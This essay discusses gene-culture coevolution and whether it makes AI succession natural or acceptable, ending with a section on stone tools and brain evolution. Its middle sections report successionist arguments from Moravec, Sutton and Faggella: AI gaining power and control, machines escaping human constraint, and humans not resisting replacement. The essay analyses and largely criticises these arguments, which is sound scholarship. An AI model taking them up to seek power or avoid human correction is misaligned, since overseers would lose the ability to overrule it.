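# Does the coevolution of humans and tools show that AI succession is natural or acceptable?

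## How genes, culture and tools shape one another

Human ancestors were making stone tools 3.3 million years ago, and since then tools and their makers have shaped each other. Some people infer that AI succession would be the next step in this process. In AI succession, AI systems would replace humans as the ones who steer the future or as the ones whose lives give it value. Whether succession would be natural and whether it would be acceptable are separate questions, but both depend on how the process has worked so far.

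The main scientific account of how humans and tools coevolve is gene-culture coevolution, which many researchers call dual inheritance theory. It holds that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that each changes the selection acting on the other. *Not by selection alone*, by Kasser, Lala and colleagues, says the theory's central concepts have changed little since Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began the work in the 1970s and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended it in 1985.

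*Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2010) defines culture broadly, as all the information that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning. This includes recipes, grammars, marriage rules and the knowledge of how to make an axe. Such information persists but slowly changes. Modern English, for example, descends from Shakespeare's but has changed enough that modern audiences need help with his plays.

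### Two kinds of inheritance

Human genes pass only from parents to children, while culture can also pass between other people. *Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2024) distinguishes vertical transmission (from parents), oblique transmission (from other members of the parents' generation) and horizontal transmission (from peers).

How much people resemble their parents depends on the trait. In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,905 university students in Australia and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. Students resembled their parents most in religiosity, politics, environmentalism and health habits, and much less in their music, reading and use of media. Resemblance is imperfect evidence of learning, because parents and children also share genes and people tend to befriend those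 who are already like them.

Whom children learn from also depends on their society. Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026), in *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, followed 60 children in southern Ethiopia for two hours each. The children of Nyangatom herders learned more from parents and other adults, while the children of the Koygu, who hunt, fish and farm a little, learned more from other children. Hunter-gatherer children do not always learn mostly from one another, however. In earlier fieldwork in central Africa, described in *The life history of learning*, the children of Aka hunter-gatherers learned mainly from their parents, especially before the age of 12, while the children of neighbouring farmers relied on peers and other adults.

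Horizontal learning matters for the theory because it speeds up change. A human genetic generation lasts two to three decades. The cultural equivalent is the time between learning something and passing it on, which ranges from seconds to decades according to *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021). After sweet potatoes that tolerate cool weather reached the New Guinea highlands a few centuries ago, populations grew explosively and several societies reorganised their economies, too quickly for genetic change to have been the cause.

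Genes and culture also differ in how they are copied. Cells copy DNA physically, and the child inherits the copy. A learner can't directly copy what a teacher knows, so a girl watching her aunt weave a basket has to work out her own way to make a similar one from what she sees of the hands and the cane.

Critics such as the anthropologist Dan Sperber have seen a serious difficulty in this. If every learner reconstructs what others do, errors should pile up as they do in the game of telephone, and whatever stays stable must owe its stability to tendencies that all human minds share. Inheritance would then explain little. Boyd and Richerson had already built a model that bears on the point, and McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, use it in reply. Suppose each learner takes the average of two teachers' behaviour and makes some error in doing so. Let V be the variance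 in behaviour across the population and ε (epsilon) the variance of the errors. After one round of learning the variance is

V' = ½(V + ε)

Averaging reduces variation, while copying error restores it. If ε is 4 and V starts at 10, V falls to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and eventually settles at 4. With perfect copying, ε is zero, so V shrinks to nothing and selection has no differences to act on. In this model, then, inaccurate learning keeps cultural evolution going. Henrich and Boyd (2002) presented models in which individuals copy very inaccurately but the population still keeps its traditions and improves them. This can happen, for example, when learners combine what they see from several people, so that individual mistakes largely cancel out. These models show that cultural evolution is possible with inexact copying, but they don't show how people actually learn.

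### How a practice spreads

A transmission bias is a tendency to copy some cultural variants, or some people, more than others. With a content bias, people copy a variant because of its own features. A story may spread because it is frightening, or a tool because it visibly works better. With a prestige bias, people copy those they admire, including habits unrelated to the reasons for that admiration. Mesoudi notes that this can set off a runaway process in which displays of prestige, such as enormous mansions, grow ever more elaborate, much as peacocks' tails did. Conformity is a bias towards whatever is common. If 70% of a population has a trait, a learner who copies someone at random has a 70% chance of adopting it, while a conformist has a higher chance.

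The simplest model of a bias needs one line. Let p be the share of people who have a favoured variant, and B the strength of the copying bias, from 0 to 1. After one round of learning the share is

p' = p + Bp(1 − p)

The programming tutorial *Model 3*, which writes the bias B as s, derives the equation as follows. Everyone who already has the variant keeps it, which gives the first p. The others, a share of 1 − p, each meet one person at random. That person has the variant with probability p, in which case the learner switches with probability B. Multiplying 1 − p, p and B gives the second term.

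If B = 0.1 and 5% of people hold a variant, the gain in one round is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.00475, so the share rises to about 5.5%. At 50% the same bias adds 2.5 points in a round, and at 95% it again adds less than half a point. The share therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends, and takes about sixty rounds to go from 5% to 95%. Many real innovations have spread along such curves, but other processes produce them too, including people working things out separately, so the shape alone does not prove that people copied one another.

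Cultural biases can be far stronger than natural selection usually is. Farmers in Iowa could first buy hybrid corn in 1928, and by 1941 nearly all of them grew it. It yielded about 20% more than the old corn. McElreath and Henrich ran a version of the equation in which the bias depends on the difference in payoff, counting each year as one generation. With a 20% advantage, the corn spread much more slowly in the model than in Iowa, and they had to raise the advantage to 50% for it to spread in 13 years. Something about how the farmers chose their corn magnified the difference in yield. The fit is rough, since real adoption lagged behind the model for about half the period and then overtook it.

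B measures how readily people switch to the variant, for whatever reason, and no term in the equation measures whether the variant benefits them. A harmful habit therefore spreads as fast as a useful one with the same B. The quick adoption of a technology is evidence that people copy it, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether it makes them better off.

### Cumulative culture and niche construction

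One idea that connects copying to human evolution is cumulative culture, which builds up over generations until no single person could reinvent it. Mesoudi's example is powered flight, which went from the Wright brothers to the Moon landing in 66 years. Experimenters have reproduced the process on a small scale by having chains of participants improve and hand on paper aeroplanes or baskets. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, the products can improve even when nobody in the chain understands why the changes help, as long as people copy the solutions that succeed. Teaching seems to matter most for things that are hard to understand. Bira and colleagues found that teaching was associated with opaque skills and knowledge, in which an observer cannot see how an action leads to its goal, and had no clear link with the number of steps in a skill.

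Cumulative culture depends on population size as well as on brains. Richerson and colleagues point out that people with the same abilities may make simple or sophisticated tools depending on how many others they can learn from. Across Oceania, larger populations have had more complex technology. Researchers have not yet agreed on what else cumulative culture requires. Mesoudi writes that only humans unambiguously have it, but *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports an experiment suggesting that at least one ingredient is not exclusively human.

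The second idea is niche construction, in which organisms change their environment in ways that alter the selection on them or their descendants. A beaver that builds a dam, for example, creates a pond where it lives and raises its young. Humans do this on a much larger scale, mostly through culture. In *The Cultural Contribution to Evolvability*, Lala and O'Brien (2023) use niche construction to reject the older view that organisms adapt to an environment they do not shape.

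### The feedback loop

These pieces form a loop. It starts when a practice spreads by social learning. For example, people who left tropical Africa for colder parts of Eurasia survived there with clothing, shelter and fire. The practice changes the environment people live in, here by opening up regions where an unclothed tropical primate would have died. Selection on genes then changes, because some bodies do better than others in the new conditions. Richerson and colleagues think stockier builds and lighter skin evolved this way, after clothing and because of it.

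In the last step, the new bodily capacities make new practices possible or old ones more worthwhile. Dairying is the usual example. It favoured adults who could digest lactose, and as they grew more common, dairying became more worthwhile. The clothing case has no such clear feedback from bodies to practices, so whether it counts as coevolution depends on the definition. Some biologists reserve the word for change that runs in both directions, while others accept any case in which culture alters selection on genes.

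Culture can also weaken selection. At high latitudes, where sunlight is weak, pale skin helps the body make vitamin D. The Inuit live very far north, yet they tan strongly. Kasser and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a diet rich in oily fish supplied the vitamin and removed much of the advantage of pale skin. Researchers call it cultural pre-emption when people solve a problem culturally before their genes can adapt to it.

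### Which side leads

Coevolutionists agree that genes and culture influence each other, but have argued since the 1980s about which has more influence. The biologist E. O. Wilson gave one answer in 1978: "The genes hold culture on a leash." He added that the leash is very long but inevitably limits human values according to their effects on the gene pool, in a passage reproduced in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*. Wilson and Charles Lumsden then developed the idea into a formal theory. Genes build the brain that does the learning, so a culture that worked against those genes would, over enough generations, decline as brains less inclined to learn it became more common.

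In Boyd and Richerson's models, useful culture favours genes for more flexible learning, which allows more culture, which favours still more flexible learning. This process has no fixed end. Culture also creates the physical and social surroundings in which selection acts on genes.

If Wilson was right, culture cannot work for long against the survival of the people who carry it, so a cultural product that replaced those people would break with gene-culture coevolution. Boyd and Richerson's view supports successionists more, since it holds that culture can drive genetic change and even lead people to behave in ways that leave them with fewer descendants. But it still offers no precedent for replacement. In these models, culture changes genes by affecting which humans survive and have children, so each round of the process involves human descendants. Richerson and colleagues compare genes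 and culture to symbiotic partners that share one body.

Waring and Wood reviewed the evidence and favoured the view that culture drives genetic evolution, though they found some signs that genes constrain culture. Languages tend to acquire colour words in a similar order, black and white first and then red, probably because of how human vision works. This constraint is weak because it affects the order of the words but not their number. The best evidence of genetic constraint is that early stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, which suggests that their makers' minds could not yet support anything more elaborate. The evidence for culture's influence includes the tripling of human brain size, long lives and the menopause, all of which may have evolved because they helped people store cultural knowledge or pass it on. Much of this evidence rests on theoretical models and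 on explanations devised after the facts were known, so it supports the culture-driven view without establishing it.

Richerson and colleagues hold that view more cautiously, conceding that their hypothesis "may not always (or ever) be correct". The difficulty is that the large modern brain appeared perhaps 150,000 years before the elaborate tools and art of the Upper Palaeolithic, so the capacity for complex culture seems to have come well before the culture that was supposed to have driven its evolution. They tentatively suggest that populations were too sparse for complex culture to build up.

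There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that either genes or culture simply leads the other. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, objected that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman had not let genes and culture evolve together, so their models could not settle how tightly one constrains the other. McElreath and Henrich present a simple model in the spirit of Rogers's work that includes both. Only the behaviour that suits the current environment brings a benefit, b. People with one gene variant find this behaviour by trial and error, at a cost c. People with another variant avoid that cost by copying a random adult of the previous generation, but gain b only if what they copy still works. In each generation, the environment changes with probability u, making all existing behaviour useless.

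Copying pays while most people are finding things out for themselves. As copiers multiply, more of what they copy is out of date, until the two types do equally well. The share of people who learn for themselves settles at

L = (b/c − 1) / (1/u − 1)

With b = 10, c = 4 and u = 0.2, that share is 37.5%. At this point 60% of people have behaviour that suits the environment, and both types average a payoff of 6, the same as in a population with no copiers. Selection on genes has determined how much people copy, as Wilson would expect, yet 40% of people follow customs that don't benefit them, and culture hasn't raised anyone's average payoff. The model leaves out selective copying and cumulative improvement, which are the most likely reasons real human culture has done better. Even so, it describes a capacity that evolved by natural selection and is stable but brings no overall benefit.

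McElreath and Henrich think that culture matters a great deal, but that over the very long run genes "must have an eventual influence". Cultural change slows as the alternatives run out, which gives slow selection on genes time to shift the result.

### How firm the theory is

The best evidence that culture shapes genes comes from roughly the last ten thousand years. Farming raised population densities, epidemic diseases followed, and gene variants that protect against malaria became common. Scans of the human genome point to many other recent changes of this kind, but in 2010 Richerson and colleagues wrote that the effects of most of the variants found were unknown, and that the evidence for older episodes was scanty.

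Selection may also explain less of human genetic history than the theory's best-known examples suggest. Kasser and colleagues draw on a comparison of ancient and present-day European DNA covering about 5,000 years, in which migration and drift (chance changes in how common a gene variant is) explained nearly all the change. The ability to digest milk was spreading in Europe over much the same period, under some of the strongest selection known in humans, but it barely affected the overall pattern. A feedback loop that works through selection can therefore explain particular traits but explain little of the overall genetic change.

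They propose widening the theory, because culture affects who moves and who has children with whom. In the islands east of New Guinea, men sailed long distances to exchange shell necklaces and armbands in a network called the kula. Across the participating islands, DNA that passes from father to son is much more uniform than DNA that passes from mother to child, as one would expect if the voyagers left children behind. A later study found that the genetic links between the islands go back thousands of years, before any archaeological trace of the kula, so older trade routes or kinship may have come first.

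Boyd, Richerson and others argue that competition between groups with different customs favoured cooperative groups, and that this shaped the genes behind human sociability. This is the most disputed part of the theory. Most biologists reject such explanations when the groups differ only in their genes, because migration soon evens out the differences. Differences in customs could survive migration, because newcomers can adopt local customs but cannot change their genes. McElreath and Henrich called the idea plausible in 2006 but "hardly yet proven empirically", and in 2024 Mesoudi still listed it among the field's open questions.

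## The argument that AI systems are humanity's descendants

Successionism is the view that AI succession would be good, or at least that people should not resist it. In models of gene-culture coevolution, every round of change passes through human parents and children, but successionists add a round that does not. Many successionists call AI systems humanity's children, but they disagree about what makes them so and why it would matter.

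### Machines as successors and as limbs

The idea dates back to June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed plants and animals. He traced them from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. He thought watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. He also thought that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as the dominant creature on earth.

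Butler expected humans to survive, kept by machines much as people keep horses and dogs. The machines would probably treat them well, because machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. He allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, since machinery was already making machinery and people had every interest in helping. Then he called on people to destroy every machine immediately, and added that if they couldn't, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but it shows that someone can accept the whole evolutionary story and still want to fight the outcome.

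Two years later Butler argued the opposite. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study"), which *Canterbury Pieces* reprints with the letter, he described machines as extra human limbs rather than creatures in their own right. In his account, our ape ancestors carried sticks for so long that they came to walk upright, and their minds grew as they handled more things. He concluded that people are children of the plough, the spade and the ship as well as of their parents. He counted an umbrella as an organ, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Because the rich command so many more of these limbs than the poor, he suggested, half seriously, that rich and poor were now the main varieties of human being.

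Butler guessed at the history of the body, but his reasoning resembles the later theory of gene-culture coevolution. It also supports the opposite conclusion to the letter's, because if tools are parts of people, progress in tools is human progress. Butler's two pieces differ over whether machines belong to the human lineage or form their own, where a lineage is a chain of originals and copies along which traits pass.

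### Culture without its carriers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea of a separate machine lineage its modern form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *Human Culture* (1989), he described culture as "a genetic takeover underway". He took the term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. In Cairns-Smith's theory, explained on the website *The Origin of Life*, the first organisms were clay crystals. Later organisms also carried a second kind of heritable material, which eventually took over completely.

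Moravec argued that our distant ancestors inherited almost everything through their genes, but that humans came to rely as well on a growing stock of information held in brains, libraries and computers. This culture still cannot survive without biological people, but each year machines do more to maintain and extend it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, our DNA "will find itself out of a job", because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next.

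Moravec had other reasons for welcoming this. He thought it a devastating loss that much of what a mind has learned dies with it, while a person's genes usually live on in children and relatives. He also believed that genes could not keep up with culture. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that humans have Stone Age brains but live among millions of strangers and do work that takes long training. He said we could change ourselves and could also build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. In his view, robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

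This account fits the theory of coevolution until Moravec's last step, which removes the people who have carried the culture in every round so far. His precedent is a conjecture about clay, though *The Origin of Life* says it is very likely that takeovers of some kind helped to produce today's genetic machinery. Even a proven case would show only that one hereditary material can replace another. The comparison with children has a similar gap. Humanity survives the death of each generation because the next one is human, so the comparison reassures only people who already count robots as family.

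The mismatch between old brains and new conditions also doesn't require a successor. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of his later book *Robot*, Moravec suggested that automation could let people return to something like their ancestral way of life. He expected "tame" machines to support humans through a comfortable retirement. But he still thought the future belonged to "wild" machines beyond human constraint, and that humanity should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

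### From replication to design

The best-known successionist argument of recent years relies much less on cultural evolution. Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as arguing that AI may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. The quoted phrase also appears in Moravec's summary of *Robot*. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gave four steps:

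1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. Because he includes augmented humans, his argument doesn't settle whether machines will succeed humans, as Butler argued in "Darwin Among the Machines", or serve as extra limbs for them, as he argued in "Lucubratio Ebria".

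The first and last steps are weaker than they look. States that agree on little else have negotiated limits on nuclear testing and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so people can restrain a technology without a world government. Intelligence clearly helped humans gain power over other animals, but among humans the most intelligent people seldom rule. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 debate in Toronto in which Sutton took part. Rifat lists among its main points that technological progress often looks inevitable, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can matter. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession will happen whatever anyone decides.

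Even if all four steps are sound, they support only a prediction, and Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a triumph of that effort. He also thinks that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and that being here first gives humans no special claim to run the future. In Toronto he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong, and that some might deserve to be treated more like citizens than tools.

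Sutton's most ambitious reason is that the shift from replication to design is one of four great stages in the universe's history, along with the formation of stars and the origin of life. Until now, he told Patel, most interesting things have arisen by replication. People can make intelligent children, for example, without understanding how intelligence works. AI systems are designed and will be able to design further AI systems, so they can change faster and in more ways than things that only replicate. At a conference in September 2025, he urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

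Moravec and Sutton therefore give nearly opposite accounts of the process. Moravec thinks AI continues cultural inheritance in a different form, while Sutton thinks design takes over from copying. If Sutton is right, the mechanism will have changed, so the long history of humans and their tools is a poor guide to AI succession. That history is more relevant if Moravec is right, but then the break that Sutton celebrates has not happened. A successionist who cites the history as a reassuring precedent has to accept that AI succession is less novel than Sutton claims.

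Sutton's account of design also doesn't fit present AI well. He describes designed intelligence as intelligence that people understand, but Patel worried about giving power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". Engineers design the procedure that trains a large model, but, like parents raising a child, they have to find out afterwards what it has learned.

Sutton says that whether AI systems would be our offspring is "our choice". But if kinship is a choice, no discovery about human evolution can establish it. Patel replied that kinship would not settle whether succession is acceptable, since people would object to handing power to future humans whom they expected to be Nazis. Sutton added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on others. An inevitable succession would not meet this condition, because many people would refuse and it would happen anyway.

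### Consciousness and human text

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended his symposium on the subject in New York in September 2025 and described it in the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told his audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch. He saw no reason to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes" if AI could carry consciousness much further and have experiences better than any human can imagine.

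This argument does not depend on coevolution, since a conscious machine from another galaxy would qualify as well as one built by humans. It does require evidence that AI systems can be conscious, because otherwise replacing humans with them would end consciousness instead of passing it on. Moravec expected machines to develop a consciousness comparable with ours. In an interview at MIT, Gabrieli Buchet and Agüera y Arcas discussed the related thesis that intelligence does not depend on the material that produces it, but a system might be intelligent without experiencing anything. Even if AI systems do become conscious, wanting more consciousness in the universe is a reason to create conscious machines, and it becomes a reason to remove humans only if the two cannot coexist.

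Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company gave Samuel a different reason to accept extinction. He said that because developers have trained AI on human text, the human spirit will in some sense live on. On this view, humanity would continue, at least in part.

The theory of cultural inheritance partly supports the claim that AI systems are humanity's descendants, since a reader can learn from an author who died centuries ago. If learning from people is enough to make someone their heir, a model trained on a vast library could count as the heir of millions of people. But writing misses much of what people learn by watching one another. Records can also survive without the people who made them, as the clay tablets of ancient Sumer have.

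Sutton's expectations weaken the claim further. He told Patel that language models merely mimic people, and that systems that learn from their own experience will probably overtake language models. He pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor by not using human knowledge. Successors of that kind would learn much less from human writing than today's language models do.

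The people at Faggella's gathering wanted different things. Samuel met transhumanists, who hope to preserve some version of humanity by enhancing it or by copying minds into computers, and posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, which shows that some people who build AI are interested in the idea, though they may not agree with it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has tried to explain why such ideas spread, which is a separate question from whether they are right.

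### Coevolution as partnership

The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee accepts even more of the evolutionary picture than Sutton does, and concludes that humans and machines are partners. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, he disputes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's use of software as a standard example of deliberate design. Dennett's case was a lift controller, whose engineer works out every behaviour in advance. Lee thinks larger systems develop differently, with programmers recombining modules that others have written, users adopting some of the results, and the rest disappearing. He cites an old remark that because builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, one could say the sea designs them. By the same reasoning, teenagers may have done more than engineers to shape Snapchat.

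Lee calls a population of programs that exchange parts a "technospecies". The software behind Wikipedia, for example, responds to its surroundings, needs electricity, repairs damage done by vandals and replicates with human help. Because it needs that help, its relationship with people is a symbiosis. People would be in serious trouble if computerised banking failed, and software would soon die out if people stopped paying for it and developing it. Lee compares technology, which helps us think, to the gut bacteria that help us digest food.

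Lee adds that software which does not benefit people will probably fail to spread. This is too optimistic, because people can readily adopt something that does them no good, such as an app they find hard to put down. He does recognise that rapid coevolution is dangerous to individuals, since whole careers can disappear. He also mentions the prediction that machines will stop depending on humans. Like Dennett, he hopes that they won't, but Dennett's hope applies only "if our future follows the trajectory of our past". Lee's case for partnership depends mainly on machines needing people, so it would be much weaker if that need ended.

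Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, bases his case for partnership on a wider view of evolution. He sees cooperation as the key to growing complexity, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). In *What Is Intelligence?*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss how the great transitions in evolution keep what came before, so that earlier forms of life survive inside later ones. Human thinking could find a new role in the same way. In *What is Intelligence?*, a 2025 talk for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas compares that role to the role of mitochondria, which were once free-living bacteria and now supply energy inside complex cells.

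In the Toronto debate he also objected to treating intelligence as a matter of dominance. According to Rifat, he said history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. People hunted the moa and the great auk to extinction, so the claim can hold only if it means deliberate extermination, though accidental extinction is equally final.

The comparison with mitochondria is also less comforting than the word "partnership" suggests. Mitochondria have survived and multiplied, but they cannot live outside the cell and do not control it. Humans in that position would survive but would have lost control of their future. This may be why Agüera y Arcas could appear as Faggella's guest in *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, part of a podcast series about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

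### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets out the full argument from coevolution to acceptance. Assembled from Moravec's account of culture, Sutton's forecast and the claim about human text, its strongest version runs as follows:

1. Tools and culture helped to make humans what they are, in body as well as mind.
2. Humanity therefore has no fixed form. It is a lineage that inherits through both genes and culture, and its later members may differ greatly from its earlier ones.
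3. AI systems come from human culture, and many of them learn from its records, so they are descendants in that lineage.
4. AI systems will come to outperform humans and will be able to carry on culture without them.
5. AI succession would therefore be the next step in the process that made us, and so would be natural.
6. People should accept, or at least not resist, the natural next step in the process that made them.
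7. AI succession is therefore acceptable.

Step 1 has good support, although the details vary from trait to trait. Opponents can accept much of step 2 as well. Samuel rejects successionism but agrees that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed the shape of our jaws, and she doesn't expect people to look the same in a million years. This gives successionists one of their best points. Our biological descendants may eventually be as strange to us as any machine, and few people regard that prospect as a disaster. Opponents can answer that a slow change may produce strange descendants without replacing anyone, because it passes through generations of people who live their own lives and can keep or reject part of what they inherit.

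Step 3 depends on what counts as a descendant. Shared genes cannot be required, because culture also passes between unrelated people. But coming from human culture is not enough, since dictionaries and spreadsheets would then count as descendants. A descendant presumably needs something more, such as the ability to hold values or to have experiences. Step 4 is a forecast, and Sutton's argument is mainly a defence of it.

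Step 6 is a moral claim that archaeology and genetics cannot establish. In his letter, Butler in effect accepts the story up to step 5 and rejects step 6. Objections to step 6 do not refute every successionist, however. Faggella can reach the same conclusion from the value of consciousness, and Sutton from his view that people have no special right to control the future, so their arguments need separate replies.

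### Four meanings of "natural"

Steps 5 and 6 connect only if "natural" means the same thing in both. The word has at least four meanings here.

One meaning of "natural" is *obeying natural law*. Everything that happens is natural in this sense. AI succession would be, and so would a successful campaign to prevent it, so being natural in this sense is no reason to prefer either.

"Natural" can also mean *continuous with the past*. Succession would be natural in this sense if the mechanisms behind earlier changes in humans and their tools also produced it. How far this is true is an empirical question. Moravec thinks the continuity is strong, while the shift from replication to design that Sutton describes implies that much of it will end.

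*Favoured by selection* means that AI systems would spread at humans' expense because they compete better. Moravec meant this when he wrote of DNA losing an evolutionary race, and Sutton's fourth step makes a similar claim about power. But selection favours whatever leaves more copies, including drug-resistant malaria parasites, and doctors do not take this as a reason to stop treating malaria.

Finally, "natural" can mean *fitting or good*, as it usually does when people call grief a natural response to a death. Step 6 is plausible only in this sense, because no other sense contains a value judgement. Evidence that succession obeys natural law, continues the past or would win a competition does not show that it is fitting.

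Successionists can still make a more modest argument from the past. Humanity has survived many rounds of coevolution with its tools, and most people alive today would not want to undo the results, which is some reason to expect the next round to be acceptable too. This inference is reasonable but limited. The people who lost out in earlier rounds left fewer descendants who could object today, so the past looks better than it was. The past is also a guide to AI succession only if the conditions that made earlier changes acceptable would still hold.

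### Who steers and whose experience counts

AI succession can mean two things. In control succession, AI systems make the decisions that steer the future, whether or not humans are still alive. In experiential succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings whose lives give the future its value.

Who controls the world is a separate question from whose lives matter. Butler's domesticated humans have lost control to machines but go on living, and their happiness still counts. Conscious AI systems might one day live alongside humans under human government, which would add new lives that matter without any succession. If unconscious machines ran the world after humans died out, they would have succeeded humans in control, but no one would be left to benefit.

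The arguments for succession therefore support different conclusions. Sutton's four steps concern power, so at most they predict control succession. Faggella's torch argument concerns experience, so it supports a right for AI systems to govern only if conscious beings would fare better under their rule. The researcher who was content for human text to survive accepted both forms of succession. In Moravec's retirement plan, humans first lose control and then fade away.

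Each form of succession would also need different evidence to justify it. Control succession requires showing that AI systems would make better decisions than people, and would keep doing so once nobody could overrule them. Experiential succession requires showing that they experience anything at all. Delegation is a much milder step than either. Letting an AI system run a power grid is not succession if people can take the job back.

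### Three questions for each case

Earlier changes in humans and their tools can support the case for AI succession only if they resemble it in relevant ways. Whether they do depends on the answers to three questions.

After farmers in Iowa adopted hybrid corn, they were still there, with children who could judge the result. Moravec's comparison of robots with children holds only if it makes no difference whether the people who hold a set of values go on living and reproducing.

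Butler's hope for kind treatment and Lee's symbiosis both depend on tools needing people to copy them, and Moravec's takeover begins when they no longer need people. This need gives people some protection, because a tool that destroyed them would disappear too. The protection is limited, since a tool can depend on people who are miserable.

Sutton's wish for voluntary change depends on people being able to notice harm and change course. So does value preservation, which is the survival of what people care about, including their ability to reconsider and correct it. For example, a farmer who regrets planting a new variety of corn can go back to the old one next spring if someone has kept the seed.

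## Stone toolmaking and the human brain

The successionist argument starts from the claim that tools helped shape human bodies and minds. Stone toolmaking is the oldest and longest-running case for testing that claim. Hominins (humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) have made stone tools for about three million years, and over that time the brain in our own line roughly tripled in size. Many researchers think that making tools, and learning from others how to make them, helped cause this growth.

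### Tools and brains over three million years

The oldest candidates for stone tools come from Lomekwi, near Lake Turkana in Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues reported in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* that the makers flaked stones and also used them for pounding. If the tools are 3.3 million years old, toolmaking began about half a million years before our genus, *Homo*, which Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya* dates to around 2.8 million years ago. However, archaeologists still dispute the geological context of the finds. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (Tennie, Snyder and Planer, 2025) left Lomekwi out of its analysis because the site has yielded so little material.

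The evidence is firmer for the Oldowan, a simple technology that appeared by about 2.6 million years ago and perhaps as early as 2.9 million. Its makers struck one stone with another to break off sharp flakes, a craft called knapping. The Acheulean followed about 1.75 million years ago and is best known for the handaxe, a large tool flaked on both faces. By about 700,000 years ago, in the late Acheulean, knappers were making thinner and more symmetrical handaxes, and they often prepared the edge of the stone before striking it. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* describes each technique as a hierarchy of actions. Removing an Oldowan flake involves four nested levels, and preparing the edge first raises the number to six.

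| Years ago | Stone tools | Typical brain volume in our line |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Lomekwi (disputed) | about 450 cm³ |
| 2.6 million | Oldowan | about 450 cm³ |
| 1.75 million | first Acheulean handaxes | 600 to 900 cm³ |
| 700,000 to 600,000 | late Acheulean | about 1,200 cm³ |
| today | | about 1,350 cm³ |

The volumes are rounded, and the earliest are based on very few skulls. Tools and brains both changed a great deal, but they did not change together. Oldowan tools show little sign of improvement over the roughly 700,000 years before handaxes appeared. *Paranthropus*, a hominin side branch whose brain never grew much, may have made Oldowan tools, and the metre-tall *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia was using stone tools within the last 100,000 years with a brain of only about 400 cm³.

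### Steady toolmaking at a Kenyan site

Archaeologists struggle to explain why early stone tools changed so slowly, and a recent discovery extends this slow change further back in time. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,290 artefacts excavated at Namorotukunan in northern Kenya, from three layers dated to 2.75, 2.60 and 2.44 million years ago. In every layer, the toolmakers had favoured chalcedony, a fine-grained stone that breaks predictably, and sharp flakes and fragments made up at least 79% of the pieces. Over the same period, the wet floodplain dried out, and annual rainfall fell from as much as 855 millimetres to under 300. Braun and colleagues infer that toolmaking was a lasting adaptation, useful in very different conditions.

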